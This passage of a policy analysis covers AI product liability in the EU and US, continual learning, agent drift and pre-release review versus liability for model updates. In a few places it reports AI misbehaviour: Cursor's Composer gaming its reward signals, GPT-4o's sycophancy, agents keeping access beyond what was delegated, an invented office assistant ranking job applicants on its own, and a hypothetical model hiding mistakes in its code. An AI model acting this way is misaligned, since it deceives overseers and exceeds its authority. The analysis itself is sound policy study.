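| Defendant | Ground for the claim | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | It made the app and answers for its components (Article 8(1)) | The app was as safe as people could expect |
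| Model provider | It made a defective component that made the app defective (Article 8(1)(b)) | The app's own design caused the fault (Article 11(1)(f)) |
| The provider's EU importer or representative, if the provider is outside the EU | It is liable alongside the provider (Article 8(1)(c)) | The model was not defective |
| Cloud host | It altered the model, for example by lowering its precision | It ran the model unchanged |
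| Doctor who recommended the app | Negligence under national law | The recommendation was reasonable |

The claim against the app maker is the strongest. A notice that the app "does not replace a doctor" wouldn't protect the maker because, under the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker also can't limit its liability to the user by contract (Article 15). A court could reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear instruction to call an ambulance.

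The app maker might also argue that bad advice is only information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of a product. This argument seems weak, because the complaint concerns how the software responds to dangerous symptoms, but courts haven't yet applied the new wording to a chatbot.

Finally, the app maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under the maker's control (Article 11(1)(e)). The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a maker that never tested the new model on emergencies can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states can exclude this defence in some cases, and Finland has always excluded it.

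The model provider has a better chance of avoiding liability. The fault may lie in the app's design if the system prompt told the model to avoid alarming people, but the provider will find it harder to blame the app if the model also downplayed emergencies under ordinary instructions.

Suppose the court finds both companies liable for €200,000. Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, which means that the user can collect the whole amount from either one. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law (Article 14). If the court divides responsibility 30% to the app maker and 70% to the model provider, several outcomes are possible:

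| Situation | User receives | App maker bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | €200,000 | €60,000 | €140,000 |
| The user collects from the app maker, whose contract caps its claim against the provider at €10,000 | €200,000 | €190,000 | €10,000 |
| The app maker has only €20,000 | €200,000 | €20,000 | €180,000 |
| The app maker has only €20,000, and the provider is not liable | €20,000 | €20,000 | €0 |

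The second row is possible because Article 15 bans such limits only when they are used against the injured person. If national contract law accepts the cap, the app maker bears most of the loss, even though the court held the provider mainly responsible.

Article 12(2) protects some small software suppliers. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software in its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that company if the software is defective. The directive gives no similar protection to a small manufacturer that buys a component from a very large company, and the health app's maker may be in that position.

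### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Under the preamble, discrimination, invasion of privacy and pure economic loss (money lost without injury or property damage) don't trigger liability by themselves.

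If a retrained hiring tool rejects an applicant because of age, the applicant therefore gets nothing under the directive and has to rely on discrimination law. Someone who loses money because their AI agent made a disastrous purchase has a similar problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers injuries but doesn't address lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

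The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of these claims. It would have worked within national negligence law instead of creating another form of strict liability. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, such as a breach of the AI Act's data quality rules, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The rejected applicant would then not have had to explain how the bad data changed the ranking, but would still have had to show that the ranking caused a loss.

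The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against giving companies more duties, but it doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act doesn't give injured people a claim for damages. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes a discussion with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

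### Are chatbots products in the United States?

US courts are still deciding whether chatbots are products or services, which matters because a person injured by a service usually has to prove negligence. The leading early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal court let much of the case continue (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). It had to assume her allegations were true at that stage, so it didn't decide whether the app had caused the death.

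Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court treated the app as a product where the claim concerned its design, but not where it concerned ideas or expressions in the app. This distinction could be hard to apply to the health app, because a user could describe the same failure as a problem with the design ("The app has no safeguard for emergency symptoms") or with the app's words ("The app told me to rest").

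*Garcia* also tested how far liability reaches along the chain. The court let the mother argue that Google was a component maker, partly because she alleged that it had substantially participated in building its models into the app, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. This argument might be harder to make against a model provider that only sold access through an API. The EU directive doesn't require the provider to have helped build the app. Character.AI agreed to settle *Garcia* and several other suits in January 2026, but the law firm McGuireWoods notes that the wider legal questions remain.

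The next large test is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of lawsuits against OpenAI that a California Superior Court judge coordinated on 3 February 2026. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and they blame its "sycophantic design" and inadequate testing. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service".

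Version records could be very important in these cases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly, so someone who used it for months may have talked to several versions. A plaintiff who blames one version will need OpenAI's records to show which conversations used it.

In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling concerned the suit's overlap with state court cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has raised that question in Florida, where it asked a court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 university shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys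 general also sued the company in October. No US appeals court appears to have settled the product question by early December.

Legislators could decide who pays instead. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. Congress appears not to have passed it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties later pushed for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. A narrower California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

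### Does joint liability solve the problem of many hands?

Joint liability leaves the companies, rather than the victim, to argue about each company's share of the responsibility. The health app's user has to show that each defendant is liable, but doesn't have to work out who caused 30% of the injury and who caused 70%. The companies are better able to argue about that because they have the contracts and test results.

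An app maker that may have to pay for harm caused by a faulty model has more reason to negotiate for notice of updates and a right to recover its losses. It may also buy insurance, and the insurer could charge less if the app maker tests every update. The app maker could then take on the retesting that nobody in the chain had been responsible for. But a small app maker that can't get such terms carries a risk it can't control.

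Insurance is also harder to provide when many products share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 app makers, each with a 2% chance of a claim each year. It expects about 20 claims a year, and if these are independent, the total will exceed 35 less than once a century. If all the apps use the same model, one bad update could cause hundreds of claims in a month. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones because they concern earlier versions. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030 (Article 20), so better evidence may take several years.

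Joint liability also requires more than one liable company. In the hospital example, an update made a risk tool more accurate, which led an unchanged alarm system to stay silent when an 81-year-old patient's heart rate rose. If she was injured, she would have a good claim against the alarm system's vendor, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products and whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so (Article 7(2)). But a court might not find the risk tool defective, since the update had made it more accurate. The alarm system's vendor would then have to pay the whole amount, with no claim under Article 14 against the company whose update set off the failure.

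Some damage would also exceed what all the liable companies together could pay. If an AI-enabled cyberattack caused €50 billion of damage covered by the directive, and the liable companies had €6 billion in assets and insurance, victims would receive 12% of their losses on average. They would face this shortfall even though member states can't cap the companies' liability. Under Article 8(5), member states may set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without using public money. A levy on AI companies could fund such a scheme, but the directive doesn't require any country to create one.

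## Do the rules still work for agents and for systems that learn from use?

Most rules on AI updates depend on an event, such as the release of a new version, so they don't suit two kinds of system. A system that keeps learning from use (continual learning) may change until each user's copy differs from the one the provider tested, even though nobody has released an update. An AI agent that chooses its own tools and steps as it works may end up doing a job that nobody gave it.

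### What had companies released by late 2026?

| Form of learning | What changes | On the market? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that the system reads again in later sessions | Yes | Delete the note |
| Central retraining | The weights of one model that all users share | Yes | Restore the previous version |
| Individual learning | The weights of each user's copy | Apparently not in general-purpose models | Restore an older copy and lose everything it has learned since |

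Memory features store notes without changing the model's weights. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, reports that newer models are better at ignoring notes that don't apply to the current task, and predicts that notes will become quite a useful substitute for real learning over 2026 and 2027.

The clearest example of central retraining is Cursor's coding model, Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its tests and releases the new version if the results are good. Cursor can repeat this process as often as every five hours.

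Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without helping anyone. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained an invalid command, so the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both, and could do so for every user at once because they all shared one model. But Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

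As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that learns from each user separately by updating its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and that well-meaning users might make it forget its original training. But research on models that change their own weights is progressing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own marked answers. The model edited its weights without conventional training, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

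### Wilf-Townsend's argument

Wilf-Townsend argued in December 2025 that continual learning would undermine several kinds of AI regulation. The argument has four premises:

1. Use can change what a model is able or inclined to do.
2. The computing power used in training then becomes a poor guide to what a particular copy can do.
3. An audit before release covers only the model that left the developer.
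4. Control passes from developers, who understand models, to users, who mostly don't.

Composer's bad habits support the first premise, at least for inclinations. Memory can have a similar effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents and found 56 in which an agent's behaviour had drifted from its role or from what the user wanted. In 43 of the 56, the drift came from something the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. These are collected incidents, so they don't show how often agents drift. The evidence that ordinary use could give a model a dangerous new ability is much weaker, and Wilf-Townsend accepts that continual learning may be little more than better memory.

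The second premise is right, but compute thresholds already had problems. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer operations to train than California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Continual learning would make this worse. Take the earlier model with 400 billion weights, for which the EU's one-third rule sets the line at 10²⁵ operations. Suppose an insurance agent's copy learns from 50,000 tokens on each of 250 working days. By the same estimate as before, a year of learning takes:

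6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10⁷) = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is less than 1/300,000 of the threshold, however much the copy has changed. A company that retrained the shared model on 3 billion tokens every five hours would pass the threshold after about 290 days, but only if somebody added up all the updates.

The third premise is only partly right. In Wilf-Townsend's example, an audited model might slowly get better at helping with biological weapons as a pharmaceutical company uses it. But an auditor could test the learning process as well as the model. For the insurance tool, the auditor could put 1,000 test copies through a simulated year of work, with some careless and some hostile users, and count how many begin to discriminate. This would miss experiences the auditor didn't think of, but it would be much better than testing only an unused copy.

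To illustrate the fourth premise, Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may not know how to detect it.

One reply is that whoever hosts the copies still controls how they learn. The host can decide what data they learn from, how quickly their weights may change and when to restore an earlier version. Cursor's corrections to Composer show that a host can exercise this control, but it is lost if the copy runs on the user's own computer. Even a host with full control may not know enough about insurance to recognise discrimination by postcode. In this example the software company seems the best party to hold responsible, because it chose to sell to insurers and could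 test for discrimination more easily than the other two parties.

A system that learns by changing its weights is also harder to correct than one that looks up stored documents. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a provider can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

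Wilf-Townsend adds that continual learning could weaken company-level regulation, since a developer's conduct before release would matter less. This is a problem only if company-level duties end at release, and they can continue after it.

### When does run-time change become a substantial modification?

Nannini and colleagues divide changes in a working agent into three groups:

| Change | Examples | Substantial modification? |
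|---|---|---|
| Expected adaptation | Choosing tools from a documented list, looking up documents, learning within one session | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
| Continued training | Adjusting weights using data from customers | Possibly, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Emergent drift | Finding unexpected uses for tools, or building up memories that gradually change the agent's work | Unclear, and impossible to judge if nobody can detect it |

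The last group fits EU product law badly. The Blue Guide's test assumes that somebody modifies a product and then supplies it again, but an agent whose memory grows every day changes without anyone doing either. The agent can also drift without new weights. *Agent Drift* (2026), which relies on simulations, attributes drift to the context and shared memory that agents build up as they work.

Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to save versions of an agent's working state, including its tools, memory and permissions, at regular intervals. The provider would compare the agent's current behaviour with that of the version it assessed, and start a review when the difference passed a set limit. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish normal variation in the agent's answers from a real change.

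It would also have to decide what to measure. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes five layers that can change: original training, later safety training, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any weights it alters during use. The paper defines total drift as a weighted sum:

D = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + α₄d₄ + α₅d₅

Each d is the change in one layer, and each α is the weight given to that change. A regulator sees only some of the layers, plus logs and behaviour. An agent's memory could therefore change a great deal while everything the regulator can see stays the same.

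Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its drift is untraceable, because they can't show that it still meets the requirements. They presented this as current law in April 2026, before the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The conclusion seems right for a hiring agent, but it would be very demanding for teams of agents, for which, the authors concede, nobody has published the tools needed to evaluate drift.

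### An office assistant that starts to choose candidates

Schnurr asks what happens when the provider of a general office assistant adds planning and the use of other software. The assistant might then contribute to a high-risk purpose although nobody deployed it for that. The steps below are an invented version of this case:

| Month | What happens | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|
| January | The company gives the assistant access to email, files and calendars | Management |
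| March | The assistant summarises CVs for an HR officer | The officer |
| May | It adds a table comparing the candidates, because its notes show that the officer usually wants one | Nobody |
| July | The officer asks it to fill Thursday's six interview slots, and it invites six of the 40 applicants | The officer asked for interviews, but not for a ranking |

By the end of July, software has turned down 34 people. The March summaries might count as a "preparatory task", which can keep a system out of the high-risk category under Article 6(3), but the July selection is much harder to describe that way.

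Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes a company the provider of a general system if the company gives that system a high-risk purpose. But the assistant's maker never offered it for recruitment, management bought it as a general tool, and the officer only wanted a full calendar. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, and asks the AI Office for guidance.

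The employer seems the most reasonable choice, because it gave the assistant access to the applications and the calendar and can check who was invited. Data protection law supports this. Nannini and colleagues cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, which confirms that an organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains responsible even when the agent acts autonomously.

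Still, an employer can't assess a hiring system it doesn't know it has. The assistant's maker could help by requiring a named person's approval before the assistant selects among people. This would have stopped the July invitations even if no one had noticed the gradual change since March. It would work less well if the officer approved every request without reading it. The maker could also make permissions expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 28 cases in which agents carried access or authority from one task into later activities that the user had not delegated.

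### What can regulators see?

Authorities would have trouble finding this assistant. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the AI Act relies largely on reports that providers submit before a system goes on the market. A report can be accurate when the provider writes it and still miss what an agent does six months later. Periodic updates help only if they cover how the agent behaves in practice. The article recommends that regulators continuously monitor agents in use, and that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that different companies already have to supply.

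The people closest to the agent have lighter duties. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but according to the article, deployers have only minimal obligations to carry out the recommended oversight. Suppliers of the tools an agent uses, such as a calendar service, often have no direct role under the Act.

Continuous monitoring would require expertise that the AI Office struggles to afford. The article puts the office's base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at the evaluator METR. The UK institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Act doesn't specify where the AI Office would get computing power for its own tests.

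### Three ways to regulate systems that learn

| Response | Privacy problem | Cost problem |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the system may learn | A filter has to read what the user provides | The system becomes less useful |
| Monitor each copy | Investigators may have to read private material | Testing costs rise with every user |
| Give the host a continuing duty | The host keeps old copies that contain personal data | Small hosts may not be able to afford it |

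A provider could let an assistant remember a user's preferred format, but not which kinds of applicant the user favours. This is fairly practical when the assistant stores what it learns as notes, because software can check each note before saving it. It is harder when the assistant learns by changing its weights, because we don't yet know whether it is possible to allow some changes and prevent others. Strict limits also remove the reason for having a system that learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that repeats a mistake after the user has corrected it a hundred times.

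Monitoring every copy would detect more, but it would be expensive and could raise many false alarms. A host that gives each of a million copies 1,000 test questions a week, at 0.2 cents per question, would spend $104 million a year. If the test wrongly flags 1% of unchanged copies, the host would also have about 10,000 false alarms to investigate every week.

Test questions avoid reading customers' conversations, but the answers may reveal what a copy has learned about those customers. Finding out why a copy changed is even more intrusive, because an office assistant's records include emails from people who never agreed to monitoring. Nannini and colleagues note that EU law generally prohibits intercepting or storing such messages without the consent of the users concerned.

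A continuing duty on the host could be much cheaper, because the host can test a sample of copies. If one copy in 1,000 has become dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous copy. Among a million copies, about 1,000 would be dangerous, and the sample would typically include three of them. The host would then have to work out what those three had in common and look for the rest. A sample of 3,000 would probably miss a fault that affected only ten of the million copies.

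*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests how to divide such work for agents. Developers would check new information before it enters long-term memory and save checkpoints so they could undo changes. Cloud platforms would keep each session separate and clear it afterwards. Somebody would also monitor the agent independently for drift, because its own reports may be wrong.

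The duty should fall on whoever controls the learning process, which may not be the company that owns the servers. The duty should also limit how long checkpoints are kept, or information that a customer has deleted could survive in an old copy. Combined with limits on what enters memory, this looks like the best of the three responses for systems that run on a company's servers. The duty can't cover copies on users' own computers, and a strict version might encourage companies to move copies there.

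### What happens when agents work in teams?

A provider might test one agent carefully, and a customer might then use nine together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, meant spending an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

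Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided up the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a good result on one task doesn't predict how a team will do on another.

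On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. The link was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

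Group chats, reviews of one another's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across the tasks.

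These were simulations with models from one developer. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour. It was given each run's result beforehand, which could have biased its classifications, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts.

The study implies fairly directly that a safety test of a single agent is weak evidence about a team of the same agents. A safety assessment required by law should therefore cover the arrangement customers will use, and a move from one agent to nine should prompt new tests even if the model stays the same.

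This result is much weaker evidence about how to divide duties among companies. It resembles Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance, and it gives some reason to doubt rules that make everyone equally responsible. But the agents shared a task and had no profits to protect, and the safety lead could open and change every file. If a law named the seller of a hospital's summarising tool as its safety lead, the seller would still need the model developer's cooperation to find out what an update had changed.

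## When should checks come before an update, and when after it?

A regulator can make a company test a changed system before anyone uses it, or let the company release the change and deal with any harm later. Checking first delays good updates as well as bad ones, but checking later may let people get hurt before anyone acts. Economists studied a similar choice for other dangerous activities long before AI.

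### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety rules, which apply before an accident, with liability, which makes the injurer pay afterwards. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if no official tells it how. Shavell identified four conditions that determine which approach works better, and they apply to AI updates as follows:

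- *Who knows the risk?* Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than the authorities do. A model provider usually knows what it changed, while a regulator may not even know that there was an update. But a company that builds a health app on someone else's model may know less than a regulator that has received complaints about ten similar apps. Sometimes nobody knows enough. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update, and an official reviewer might not have had one either.
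- *Can the injurer pay?* Suppose a company is worth €1 billion, and its update has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only €1 million. It has no financial reason to spend €10 million on a test that would remove the risk. This favours rules before release.
- *Will anyone sue?* Rejected job applicants may not know that software was involved, and if only one injured person in twenty sues, the company pays for about 5% of the harm. This also favours rules before release, especially where updates are silent.
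- *What does each system cost?* Courts spend money only when somebody makes a claim, but a regulator that reviews every update has to examine the harmless ones too. Cursor can update its coding model every five hours, which would mean about 1,750 reviews a year for one product. This favours liability for small, frequent updates.

For many AI systems, some conditions favor checks before an update and others favor checks after it. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability is weaker when injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. For AI, a regulator could set a minimum level of testing for everyone and rely on liability to make companies do more when they know an update is unusually risky.

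Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar position in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei wants new safety rules in addition to liability, and doesn't think that following them should by itself exempt a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

A company can often withdraw a bad software update, an important fact that Shavell's conditions leave out. If it does so within a day, checking afterwards may be good enough even when nobody sues.

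### A simple model

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers to compare reviewing an update before release with releasing it immediately and monitoring it.

- *p* is the probability that an update is bad.
- *r* is the number of days that a review takes, and *c* is the share of bad updates it catches.
- *b* is what a good update is worth each day.
- *h* is the harm that a bad update causes each day, and *d* is the number of days before the company withdraws it.
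- *K* is additional harm that withdrawing the update can't undo. For example, if a model has given someone working instructions for a weapon, restoring the old model won't take them back.

Review is worthwhile when:

p × c × (h × d + K) > (1 − p) × b × r

The left side is the expected harm that review prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that people lose while good updates wait.

Suppose that one update in fifty is bad (p = 0.02), review catches 70% of them (c = 0.7) and takes 60 days, a good update is worth 1 a day, and a bad one costs 100 a day. The right side is then 0.98 × 1 × 60 = 58.8, and the left side is 1.4 × d + 0.014 × K. If K is zero, the two sides are equal when d is 42 days. The table also uses some of the detection times calculated earlier for hospitals that check an X-ray tool, and assumes that they withdraw a bad update as soon as they detect it:

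| Situation | d | K | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even point | 42 days | 0 | 58.8 | 58.8 | Equal |
| Faster detection | 30 days | 0 | 42 | 58.8 | Monitoring alone |
| Faster detection, but some permanent harm | 30 days | 2,000 | 70 | 58.8 | Review |
| Twenty hospitals pool their results | 14 days | 0 | 19.6 | 58.8 | Monitoring alone |
| The same, but correct answers take six months | 196 days | 0 | 274 | 58.8 | Review |
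| One hospital checks alone | 287 days | 0 | 402 | 58.8 | Review |

The same tool can therefore need a review in one health system and not in another, depending on how well the hospitals share their results. The quality of the review matters as much. If a review catches 30% of bad updates instead of 70%, the break-even point rises from 42 days to 98.

The model also gives the longest review that would be worthwhile. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o about five days after it began releasing the sycophantic one. With d = 5 and the other values unchanged, a review of up to seven days would be worthwhile, but a 60-day review would not. Even the shorter review would have worked only if it tested for flattery.

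For the most dangerous systems, the choice depends almost entirely on p, the chance that an update is bad, and K, the permanent harm a bad update could cause. Suppose that harm is 10 million. If the chance of a bad update is one in 100,000, a review prevents expected harm of about 70, which exceeds its cost of about 60. If the chance is one in a million, the review prevents only about 7. Two experts who disagreed only about this chance could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and we couldn't determine from existing data which of them was right.

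### What the model leaves out

Any rule that requires review needs an emergency route, because some updates are urgent. If attackers are already using a security flaw, a repair might be worth 50 a day instead of 1, and delaying it for 60 days would lose about 2,940 in value. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that an auditor could authorise early use of one named version, only to respond to a specific incident, and that another body would then confirm or revoke the decision. A narrow exception is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason to call ordinary updates emergencies.

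If each review before release takes 60 days, a company may combine a year of small improvements into one large update, which is harder to test and makes a fault harder to trace. It might also do less testing of its own because it expects the regulator to find any problems. But a company that expects a strict reviewer may be more careful from the start, so the review could prevent some bad updates that the reviewer would never have caught.

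The model also adds up benefits and harms as if they went to the same people. A faster hiring tool benefits the employer, while applicants suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. A regulator might reasonably give more weight to harm that falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

Finally, review doesn't replace monitoring. In the example, it misses 30% of bad updates, and somebody still has to find those after release.

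### Should frontier models need approval?

Under approval regulation, which the FDA uses for new drugs, a company can't sell a product until an authority has judged the evidence and given permission. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that simply copying this approach would work for frontier models. A drug is a specific substance for a specific illness, but it is hard to say what the product is when a company keeps changing a model and other companies build on it. Regulators also don't know all the kinds of harm to look for. Carpenter and Ezell see more promise in learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving the tests.

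The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was more hopeful in *Safe before sale* (2023). It emphasised that the FDA makes developers prove that their products are safe and can demand information throughout a product's life. *Certified Safe* (2024) also argues for seriously considering approval of frontier models, but lists several preparations that should come first. It notes that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices. Officials can therefore review a lot of software, but most of those devices do one medical task, so they are much easier to test than a model that can write code, give legal advice and plan a cyberattack.

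The best argument for requiring approval before release is that a developer without convincing evidence of safety has to wait, which gives it a strong reason to improve its tests. If approval isn't required, an authority has to show that a model is dangerous before it can stop a release, even though the developer has most of the information. Approval matters most where K is large, because a fine or a recall after a catastrophe would come too late.

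The best argument against approval is that nobody yet knows which tests would be convincing. A regulator might reject useful models because their developers can't prove they are harmless, or approve a dangerous one because it passed the wrong tests. People might then trust the approved model more than they should. While a model awaits approval, a foreign competitor outside the regulator's control may also release a similar one, a problem the FDA rarely faces.

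### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined principles for a US law on frontier AI. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Part of the plan therefore resembles approval regulation, but it goes further than a check before sale because it also covers models that a company does not release.

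The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could later extend the period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. If each new model speeds up work on the next, the time available to find a fault could shrink with every generation.

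Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh explains that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that 14 days is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to competitive and investor pressure. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

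Some critics think the proposed wait is far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay was small because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

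Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and they don't confirm each other because both come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, along with limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

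In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do. Häggström calculates that six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days, even if humanity were six generations of models away from losing control. Amodei rejects the general idea of a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks this risk is a reason to seek an international agreement, since the US lead over China is too short for a long slowdown by the US alone.

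These calculations measure how much a wait would delay dangerous AI, but a wait can also be useful if testers find a problem during it. Suppose a new model tends to hide mistakes in its code, and testers need six weeks to discover this. A 60-day wait would let them find the fault before the model helped write its successor's training software, whereas with a 14-day wait the model might already have been doing that work for about a month. The benefit would depend on how the company used the time, so a wait makes most sense when the law also requires tests and somebody can extend the wait if the results are bad.

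A legislator would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". A similar proposal, which annawang published before Amodei's essay, would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because that comparison point stays fixed, a company couldn't avoid the rule by making one large improvement in ten small steps. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each version's weights, and could use a covered version only for safety testing until the wait was over.

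### Is it regulatory capture?

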